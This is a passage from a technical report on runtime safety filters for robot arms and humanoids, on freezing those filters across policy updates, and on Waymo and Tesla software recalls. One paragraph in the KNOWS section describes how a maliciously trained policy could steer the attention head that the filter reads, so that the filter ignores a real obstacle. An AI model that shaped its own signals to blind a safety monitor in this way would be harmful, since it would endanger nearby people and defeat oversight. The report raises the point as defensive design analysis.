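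Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments suggest that perception is not the main cause of the collisions. With a filter that guarded only the gripper, collisions occurred in 31.3% of runs when the filter relied on cameras, and still occurred in 21.9% when it received the obstacle's exact shape and position. Some of these were minor, since the benchmark counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touches it.

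Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm. π0.5 hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the paper shows this on video and gives no success rate.

The distance calculation and the correction are good candidates for freezing. They take about a third of a millisecond per step and use nothing from inside the policy. Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced the vision-language model in AEGIS with another one and kept the geometry, so the two parts can be separated. The fixed gripper ellipsoid is a weaker point because it doesn't include whatever the gripper is holding. If an update taught the arm to carry longer items, a frozen filter would cover too small a volume.

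The vision-language model is much harder to freeze because it has to recognise whatever appears on the table for as long as the robot is in use. The safety layer can't prevent collisions with obstacles the model misses. But if the maker keeps updating the model, a bad update can disable the safety layer even if its geometric code stays the same.

### Reading the policy's attention

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If the obstacle then moves, the filter still keeps the gripper away from the obstacle's old position.

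Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow model in *Your Model Already Knows* by using information from inside the policy. A transformer network such as π0.5 contains many attention heads, which assign a weight to each part of the input. The researchers found one head in the twelfth layer whose weights concentrate on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, removes that object from the list of obstacles and keeps the gripper away from all the others. A small tracking network updates every object's position at each step. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available.

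Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that cross the workspace in 1.5 seconds. They compared KNOWS with a filter that knew exactly where the obstacle started but never updated its position, as a stand-in for the AEGIS design. These are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

| Moving obstacles | Collisions | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 21% |
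| Obstacle position fixed at the start | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 56% |

A filter with an outdated position was hardly better than no filter. When the obstacles stayed still, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of runs, slightly more than the 21% for the fixed filter, which had the advantage of exact information.

KNOWS would be the hardest of these filters to keep fixed when the policy is updated. Park and colleagues chose its attention head by running π0.5 on four tasks and comparing all the heads. New weights could move the useful signal to another head or make it less clear. The researchers expect the method to work on other transformer policies, but they expect attention to be less reliable in weaker ones. A maker could quickly repeat the selection after every update, but the safety layer would then have a setting that changes with each policy.

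KNOWS sensibly treats everything as an obstacle when the attention is too blurred for any object to stand out clearly. This doesn't help when the attention is concentrated on the wrong object. An attacker who could install a new policy might train it so that this attention head points at a glass while the arm swings towards it, and the filter would then remove the glass from its list of obstacles. The mathematical guarantee covers malicious policies only if the filter gets its information from a source other than the policy.

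### Guarding the whole arm and the object it holds

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still knock a bottle off the table. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, VLPSA, covers the whole arm and anything it is holding.

VLPSA doesn't name obstacles. On the real robot, laser scanners and depth cameras mark which small cells of the workspace contain something. The filter then calculates *h* throughout the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

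∇²*h* = *f*, with *f* < 0 in free space and *h* = 0 on every obstacle's surface.

The solution is zero at each obstacle's surface and rises smoothly away from it, which makes it suitable as a barrier function. The filter applies the barrier constraint at hundreds of points over the arm. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between those points, so that nothing can slip between them. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object.

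Small cells are slow to process. One update took 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds by using 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells only around the task.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of runs, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. Most of the improvement came from the extra points that protect the held object. Without them, the collision rate was 23.3%. But the arm completed 55.5% of tasks with VLPSA, compared with 68.1% with AEGIS. In some failures, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let the arm touch. In others, the arm needed a long detour that the policy did not plan. The share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same for both filters, 52.1% and 54.4%. VLPSA is still preferable for a robot beside people because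 its failures are mostly unfinished tasks instead of collisions.

The researchers also ran VLPSA on a real Franka arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. A person and a ball repeatedly got in the way during one continuous trial. The arm completed the task twice, and *h* stayed positive throughout. This shows that the filter can run fast enough with real sensors, but one trial is little evidence of how often it would fail.

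A maker could freeze more of VLPSA than of AEGIS or KNOWS. VLPSA's laser scanner can detect an object without recognising it, so anything unfamiliar counts as an obstacle by default. The learned part is a detector that finds the object to pick up and the place to put it, so that the filter can remove both from its obstacle map. If a frozen detector fails to recognise a new product, the arm cannot pick it up, which is inconvenient but safe. Mistaking a hand for the product would be much worse, because the filter would stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

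The guarantee assumes that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle and that the arm's motors follow the filter's commands closely. An obstacle can also move too fast for the filter to update its map or for the arm to get away.

### Following a moving hazard at low cost

Agarwal and Raghunathan kept AEGIS's method of finding one obstacle at the start, but they cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and move the obstacle's ellipsoid as the obstacle moves. The filter tracks the obstacle with optical flow, which measures how small patches shift between camera images. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop processor and, unlike the tracking in KNOWS, doesn't need a neural network.

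In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, including one where the hazard stayed still, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. Task success barely changed. Counting only runs in which the robot touched the hazard, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

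A maker could freeze the five ellipsoids and the optical flow, since neither involves learning, but the filter still depends on a vision-language model to name the hazard. In 6 of 624 runs, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object. The average collision rate was the same as when the researchers supplied a corrected name, so a maker who checked only the average after an update would have missed the problem.

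When the filter cannot find any permitted command, it sends the policy's original command to the arm. This behavior would be dangerous to build into a fixed safety layer. KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead, which is a much better default for an arm that can rest on its brakes.

### Learned filters and unfamiliar policies

Researchers have trained safety filters for hazards that are hard to write as a formula. A spill is one example, because it can't be represented with the ellipsoids and grids used for collisions.

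Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, built such a filter for an arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. People labelled camera images by whether they showed a spill. The researchers then trained a neural network to take the current images and a proposed command and estimate how safe the future would be if the robot carried out that command and then behaved as cautiously as possible. At each step, the filter samples thousands of commands and, among those that pass the barrier condition, chooses the one closest to the policy's command.

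The researchers identified a flaw in how earlier filters of this kind were trained. The training data came from a cautious safety policy, which might never grasp the bag. Once installed, the filters had to evaluate commands from a task policy that grasps, drags and lifts. Their estimates for these commands were poor because the training data contained few of them.

They remedied this by taking half of the training data from the task policy. They tested the effect by having the arm perform a fixed lift that always spilled the sweets without a filter. When the filter was trained without the task policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials, more often than when the training included that data.

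A further experiment tested the complete method, which also smooths the network's safety estimates, with a learned policy in 60 trials per filter. Without a filter, the robot spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched abruptly to the safety policy prevented every spill but left success at 38%, because the robot stalled instead. The complete method also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%.

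This remedy makes the filter depend on a particular policy. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the task policy stays the same while the filter trains. If an update taught the robot to grip the bag differently, the filter would again have to judge commands unlike those it trained on, and a frozen filter could not learn from the new policy's data. Long and colleagues' humanoid stop controller had a similar weakness. The robot fell more often when the states came from a policy the controller had not trained on.

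A maker could still freeze a learned filter and test it against each new policy before release. But if the filter performed poorly, the maker would have to change the policy rather than the filter.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar situations

A safety filter can correct every action properly and still prevent the robot from doing its task. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights rare in π0.5's training data. The arm avoided the obstacle, but the policy then behaved erratically and did not return to the task.

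*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a small drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct route. The researchers used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with a filter that follows the AEGIS design.

They trained each model on three sets of 200 demonstrations, 50 of which were ordinary ones shared by all three sets. The other 150 were also ordinary in the first set. In the second, they varied, taking curved or sideways routes with nothing in the way. In the third, they went around an obstacle on different sides. With the filter on, the arm avoided collisions in every run. The table shows how often it also completed the task, out of 20 runs each.

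| Model | Demonstrations | Sponge in basket | Drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 5% | 5% |
| π0.5 | Varied routes | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5 | Around obstacles | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Varied routes | 75% | 70% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Around obstacles | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, π0.5 with ordinary training completed the sponge task in 30% of runs and the drawer task in 45%, but it hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter, it avoided the obstacle but rarely completed either task. Training on varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even though none of them were recorded with an obstacle in the arm's path.

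The demonstrations were not a substitute for the safety filter. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task runs after training on demonstrations with varied routes, and in 65% after training on demonstrations of routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%.

These results are mostly favorable for a maker with a frozen filter, because it can prepare a new policy for corrections by recording more varied demonstrations, without knowing exactly how the filter works. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task with ordinary ones of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, up from 5%.

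### Changing the policy under one filter

If a robot's safety filter is frozen, the same filter has to work with each updated policy. None of these experiments follows a product through a series of real updates, but several test different policies with the same filter.

Huang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a test of a fixed filter across updates to a vision-language-action model. Training two models on each of three datasets produced six policies, and the filter prevented collisions under all six. Given the 240 runs in the table, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 80. All the policies also performed the same two tasks, with one clearly visible obstacle at a time. The experiment therefore supports keeping the filter unchanged when an update improves an existing skill, but it does not cover updates that add a new skill.

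Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a smaller change, one that a maker might regard as harmless. To make π0.5 run faster, they removed unused space from the model's input and halved the number of steps it takes to generate each movement, without changing the weights. In the moving-hazard test, this made no significant difference to task success without the filter, but with the filter on, task success fell by 4.2 percentage points while collisions hardly changed.

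A maker that tested the faster version only without the filter would have missed this loss. Counting the filter's corrections would not have revealed it either, because the filter corrected about a quarter of commands in every version. The maker also needs to measure how many tasks the robot completes with the filter on.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied one learned filter to several policies. The policies controlled Unitree Go2 robot dogs in a simulated game in which an attacker has to reach a line and a defender has to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained policies with four standard methods that teach safety and winning together, then added the filter. They also trained a fifth policy, S2C, with the filter on from the start.

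| How the policy learned safety | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Penalty that adjusts during training | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
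| S2C, trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

The filter's effect varied widely by policy. It greatly improved the least safe one, but the policy that had won most often without a filter became no safer and won a third less often. In a more symmetrical version of the game, the filter made all four policies safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

These results show that a maker cannot assume a learned filter tested with one policy will protect the next one equally well. They don't prove that learned filters are always less dependable than geometric ones, because a game against an opponent is much harder to keep safe than a table with one obstacle.

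### Training the policy with the filter on

S2C's results suggest that a maker can avoid both lost performance and constant corrections by training each new policy with the deployed filter already running, so that the policy can learn to work with the corrections. This approach builds on the theorem by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter need not reduce the best performance achievable safely. Wu and colleagues extended that result to games between two robots.

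S2C first trains the filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The filter then stays fixed while the policy learns to win. S2C won 76.5% of the symmetrical games, while the best of the eight alternatives won 56.0%. The researchers think the filter helped by keeping the robot from falling, so training could focus on tactics such as feints.

S2C also ran on a real robot dog against a person, for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It achieved its goal in 70% of rounds in each role, and stayed safe in 80% of rounds when attacking and 90% when defending. These results were better overall than those of the other policies tested, but well short of what a safety layer should achieve. The theory assumes a perfect filter, which the neural network used in practice only approximates.

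Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the idea to a humanoid. Their filter, a network trained alongside the policy, corrects the policy's commands. The policy learns only to do its task well through the filter, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. In simulation, a Unitree G1 had to walk as instructed without any part of its body entering a protected space, such as one occupied by a person. It succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4% for an unfiltered walking policy, and its task score was 97% of that policy's.

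A much simpler filter did almost as well. It used a hand-written rule to limit the walking speed and direction sent to an ordinary policy that had not trained with it. At one setting, it matched the 99.95% of runs that stayed safe and kept 90% of the task score. At another, it kept 97% of the score and stayed safe in 99.71% of runs, or about 12 failures in 4,096 runs instead of two. Some makers might accept the extra failures because engineers can inspect the rule before freezing it.

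The humanoid also had to stay out of the protected space after somebody pushed it. It did so in 85.5% of runs with FAITH and 84.5% with the best setting of the simple rule. After a hard push, FAITH made the robot fall away from the protected space. Zhang and colleagues count such a fall as safe because they define safety as protecting the person. In a warehouse, the robot might fall on somebody standing on the other side.

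Zhang and colleagues also tested a frozen learned filter directly, in two simple simulations. They trained a filter and policy together, froze the filter, and trained a new policy through it. In a task with a simulated car, the new policy was safe in every run and scored 18.5, compared with 19.2 for the original. In a task with a point moving along a line, the new policy was safe in 99.98% of runs, compared with 100% for the original. When the researchers trained the car's policy without the filter and added it only afterwards, the score fell to 9.0.

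This is encouraging evidence that a maker can reuse a frozen learned filter, but each new policy had the same task as the one it replaced. A policy with a new task could take the robot into states missing from the filter's training data, and training the policy cannot correct the filter's estimates there. It may even increase the danger, because if the policy learns only from its task score, training will encourage any dangerous action that the filter wrongly permits and that earns a higher score.

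Training with the filter on is also harder for vision-language-action models because they learn mostly from human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained their policies by trial and error in thousands of simulated copies of the robot. For vision-language-action models, training on varied demonstrations, as Huang and colleagues did, is more practical for now.

Training with the filter on does not give a learned filter a formal guarantee of safety. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller lacks one because of approximations and learning errors, and they demonstrated it on a physical humanoid without reporting failure rates. Nakamura and colleagues likewise say that they cannot formally guarantee safety because parts of their filter are learned. A maker who freezes such a filter can rely only on test results, which apply to the policies and situations tested.

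## Recalls of learned driving software

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, repeatedly updates the software in its driverless robotaxis. That software relies heavily on learned models, and the company's recall reports describe how several updates performed on public roads. Waymo owns every car, so it does not have to wait for customers to accept a download, as Ford and Volvo did, and it can repair the whole fleet in about two weeks. However, cars continued to make similar mistakes after the repair.

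### A release that changed how cars treated school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The stop arm is a folding sign on the side of the bus, and drivers generally have to wait until the bus driver folds it back in. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, lists this as the first known case of a fault that led the company to recall 3,067 cars.

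The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the path.

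A frozen safety layer that took its information from the policy could fail in the same way after an update.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in illegal bus passings. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. The car had come out of a side street and, according to NHTSA, failed to stay stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software ranks staying stopped for an active school bus above getting out of another vehicle's way.

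Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had the repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Violations after the repair

The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations. In a letter to Waymo, it listed 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have received the repair until 17 November, which weakens those five violations as evidence against it.

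The later cases are harder to dismiss. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, and School Transportation News reported a total of 24 by mid-January. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

The district's count could not yet show whether the repair had helped. The district recorded four more violations in about six weeks, a lower rate than the autumn's 1.5 a week. But if two of those weeks were holidays, the autumn rate would have produced only about six violations. If violations occur independently and six are expected, there is more than a one-in-four chance of seeing four or fewer.

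One of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo that met an oncoming school bus on 12 January. The car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

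The November repair corrected how the software ranked two goals, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. A violation after the repair therefore does not prove that the repair failed to fix the ranking, although the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever the cause.

Talk1370 reports that the board later added a violation from 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

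A query is a request for information, not a finding that the repair failed. The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

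Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, and officials there said human drivers committed the vast majority (School Bus Fleet). Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. But human drivers make these mistakes individually, while one Waymo software release put the same mistake in 3,067 cars.

### Why a distance limit cannot cover a stop arm

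A frozen minimum distance would not have stopped the car in Austin. At least one full traffic lane separated it from the bus, so it could pass without coming close to anything. To forbid the manoeuvre, a safety layer would need to establish four things:

1. The large vehicle ahead is a school bus.
2. Its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.
3. The road is divided, or it isn't.
4. The law at that location requires the car to wait.

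Community Impact (2025) explains that drivers in Texas on both sides of the road must stop unless the bus is on the opposite side of a divided highway. The street in the January case was undivided. If it had been a divided highway, the car could lawfully have passed the bus at the same distance.

Recognising the bus and its signals requires a trained vision model that works on new bus designs, in bad weather and when the lights are partly hidden. The layer also needs a current map and the traffic law of each state. Freezing all this raises the same problem as freezing the vision-language model in AEGIS, and traffic law can also go out of date.

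A cruder rule could be frozen in the safety layer, such as one that makes the car crawl past any large stationary vehicle. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 20.6 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on that street, but only 0.8 metres from 5 miles per hour. If a child stepped out from behind a bus five metres ahead, only the slower car could stop in time. The rule needs only a laser scanner, so it would still work after any number of policy updates and changes in the law.

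A frozen layer of this kind reduces the harm a violation can do but does not prevent it. The car would still pass the bus illegally, and it would also crawl past every parked lorry.

Waymo made a related argument in its recall report, telling NHTSA that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. The absence of collisions is consistent with this claim but is weak evidence for it. Even if one passing in ten caused a collision, a dozen passings would often produce none.

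### Closed freeway lanes and a recall without a remedy

Waymo has had the same trouble with roadworks, over a longer series of events. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two accounts of the November recall, Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

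| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars | Restricted freeway driving again and sent new software to 3,871 cars by 29 June |
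| 1 October to 6 November | Drove in closed freeway lanes, eight incidents | Sent an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, three cars | Stopped all freeway trips after California banned them |

In May, the cars got into the closed lanes by driving between the cones. A filter that treats every object as an obstacle, such as the one Wilkinson and colleagues built for robot arms, would have kept the cars from hitting a cone. But it would have treated the gap between two cones as free space, because a distance calculation doesn't account for the convention that a row of cones closes a lane.

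Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one.

The June software was supposed to correct both causes, but at least 11 more incidents followed in the autumn. The repair may still have had some effect. The first recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth, and Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by then.

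California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Its concerns included roadworks and a Waymo that had tried to get past police officers holding back traffic. Within a week, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

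On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no remedy for it on 30 November. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall. This second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

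Fixed traffic rules are hard to apply at intersections where an officer is directing traffic. Even a simple rule like "never cross on red" needs an exception, because drivers have to cross on red when the officer waves them through.

A simple layer could, however, keep the cars off freeways using the car's position and a map. Waymo used the same kind of restriction for floods. In a recall filed in May, it reported that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Until it had a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps, and NHTSA records that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. Such restrictions work without solving the perception problem. If Waymo had built a permanent freeway ban into its cars from the start, none of the incidents in the table could have happened, but it could never have offered freeway trips.

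### What the injury-crash comparison measures

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its latest analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Around the time of the school bus recall, the company put the reduction at 80%, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

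The analysis divides the number of injury crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo does the analysis itself, and the human rate is partly an estimate because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Still, a difference of 82% over so many miles is too large for modest errors in the human rate to explain.

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still get worse at one task after an update. The crash comparison could not have revealed the fault of autumn 2025, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to the crash count. The latest figures also stop in June, before the autumn incidents on freeways. Because they pool many software versions, they can't show whether a particular release made the cars better or worse.

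### Tesla's withdrawn release of October 2021

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance program, to a group of customers who were testing it. The update disturbed a safety function, and within hours some customers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Recall 21V-846 covered 11,704 cars.

In its recall report, Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer. This made the neural networks that process camera images run less regularly than they should. The networks then produced wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, so a car ahead that was driving normally could register as coming closer. The automatic emergency brake used those speeds and responded as it would to a real threat.

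Emergency braking is a safety layer in that it can override the driver, whether human or software. In these cars, it shared chips and camera networks with the driving program, so an update meant to improve the driving could set off the brakes. A separate braking computer with its own radar would have been much less likely to be affected by such an update.

Tesla stopped the release, temporarily turned off collision warning and automatic emergency braking in affected cars, and went back to the previous version. It sent out a corrected version on 25 October. Being able to turn off emergency braking remotely was useful, since braking hard for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash, but it left those cars without automatic emergency braking for a short time.

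Tesla made a later and much larger remote repair in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update added more warnings and checks. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether this was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had the update. It also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The query was not a finding that the remedy had failed, but the objection about reversibility is a good one, because a safety repair that drivers can undo protects only those who leave it on.

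### How retraining can break a working behaviour

A regression occurs when a new software version fails at something the old one did correctly. Ordinary programs have regressions too, but programmers can often see which functions a change affects. In a neural network, all behaviours share the same weights, so retraining to fix one can alter any of the others.

The mathematics is short. Let *L*<sub>A</sub> measure the network's error on the behaviour that engineers want to fix, and *L*<sub>B</sub> its error on another behaviour that already works. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that reduces *L*<sub>A</sub> fastest, which is −∇*L*<sub>A</sub>. To a first approximation, the other error then changes by

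Δ*L*<sub>B</sub> ≈ −η ∇*L*<sub>A</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>B</sub>.

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and *L*<sub>B</sub> rises. For example, in a network with two weights, where ∇*L*<sub>A</sub> = (2, 1), ∇*L*<sub>B</sub> = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, one step lowers *L*<sub>A</sub> by 0.5 and raises *L*<sub>B</sub> by 0.1.

Developers usually protect old behaviour by keeping examples of it in the training data. If the step follows the sum of both gradients, (1, 2), the first error falls by 0.4 and the second by 0.1. The repair is slightly slower, but neither error grows. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the gradients rarely balance this neatly. More importantly, the method protects only the behaviours that somebody thought to include.

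Waymo's school bus fault was a related kind of regression. The company reported that it had changed its prediction method but did not say whether this involved retraining. The change broke a separate downstream feature that used the predictions. Splitting the software into parts therefore doesn't prevent regressions if one part depends on another's output.

### Testing a new version before release

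Makers look for regressions by running the old and new versions through the same situations. The cheapest way is to replay sensor recordings from earlier drives, but a replay becomes unrealistic once the new version departs from the recorded drive, because the recorded vehicles cannot react. Makers also use simulations in which other road users respond to the car, followed by test tracks and a staged release.

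In December 2025, Waymo described how it corrects faults in its driving software. A model called the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour, and the company uses those cases to train better responses. The Critic then checks in simulation whether the changed software still has the problem. This process suits faults that have already occurred on the road, but it is less certain to catch new ones, such as a car mistaking itself for an obstruction.

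An overall score can also hide a regression. If school buses appear in one of every 10,000 test situations, a version that fails all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points. Makers need a separate pass mark for each serious hazard, and enough examples of each. A maker needs about 1,500 encounters with school buses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of every 500. Simulation can supply that many in a day, but the simulated buses must behave enough like real ones to trigger the fault.

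The recall reports give some idea of how much testing a repair gets. Waymo installed the school bus hotfix in the first cars six days after deciding on it, and reported "successful validation" in between. The first cars received the freeway repair about four weeks after the incidents of 18 May. Waymo kept its cars off freeways during that time, which let it test without exposing road crews to the known fault. It did not suspend service around schools, so at least some of its cars drove among school buses with the fault during the eight weeks between the first known case in September and the last car's update in November.

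## Designs that fix some limits and let others change

Waymo used a map restriction to keep its cars off freeways while it repaired the software that misread roadworks. A robot maker can similarly freeze a few simple limits in its product and keep updating the parts that interpret the scene.

Factory arms already restrict changes to their safety settings with a password. But anyone who learns the password can make a setting more dangerous as easily as they can make it safer. Several designs go further, though most are still proposals or laboratory work. One exception is an update system that splits its signing keys, which device makers can already buy.

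### A frozen core under a changeable outer layer

The simplest design has a frozen core that caps force and speed and can stop the robot. Above it, an updatable outer layer uses cameras, maps and learned models to set stricter limits for the situation. If the core's speed cap is *v*<sub>core</sub> and the outer layer requests *v*<sub>outer</sub>, the robot enforces

*v*<sub>max</sub> = min(*v*<sub>core</sub>, *v*<sub>outer</sub>).

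An attacker or a bad update can set *v*<sub>outer</sub> to any value, and the robot will still never exceed *v*<sub>core</sub>. The robot loses only the protection that the outer layer added, though that loss can be large. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) gives limits for an Amazon Robotics warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 metres per second. The robot should slow to 1 m/s within 2 metres of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. If the core contains only the 2 m/s cap and the outer layer misses a person, the robot approaches at full speed. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.87 metres to stop from 2 m/s, compared with 0.09 metres from 0.5 m/s.

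The maker could make the slower speeds permanent too. But a core that relies on a laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a shelf, so the robot would have to move very slowly past both.

In Negri's baseline design, the local safety logic can only allow normal driving or trigger an emergency stop. He proposes adding a supervisor above the navigation computer that would watch for unfamiliar camera images, worn sensors and delays, and could slow the robot instead of stopping it. He also analyses dangers that arise without any part breaking. In one scenario, new lighting reduces the robot's perception accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. In another, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels an extra 0.32 metres during the added delay. A maker is unlikely to foresee every such change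 before freezing a layer, which is a good reason to keep the supervisor updatable. As of March 2026, Amazon Robotics had not yet scheduled its first pilot, which would involve ten robots for 30 days.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety modules should be separate from the policy, because training a policy to behave safely leaves nothing to stop it when the training fails. A filter that checks only motion cannot detect that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose a decision gate that screens the robot's plans and an action gate that checks its motor commands, neither of which the policy can bypass.

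Their example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while holding the pan. In their design, the robot instead treats the area within 1 metre of the child as forbidden because the pan is hot. It would use 0.3 metres if it only had to avoid a collision. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it to put the pan down somewhere farther away. They don't report a test of this example, but it shows a real problem with a core whose only response is to stop.

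Kim and colleagues want every module to be independently updatable and don't propose freezing any, but their division also suits a maker who wants to freeze part of the system. The 0.3-metre clearance depends only on geometry, so it could go into the fixed core, while the rule about hot pans needs a model that can recognise one.

### The cost of each added module

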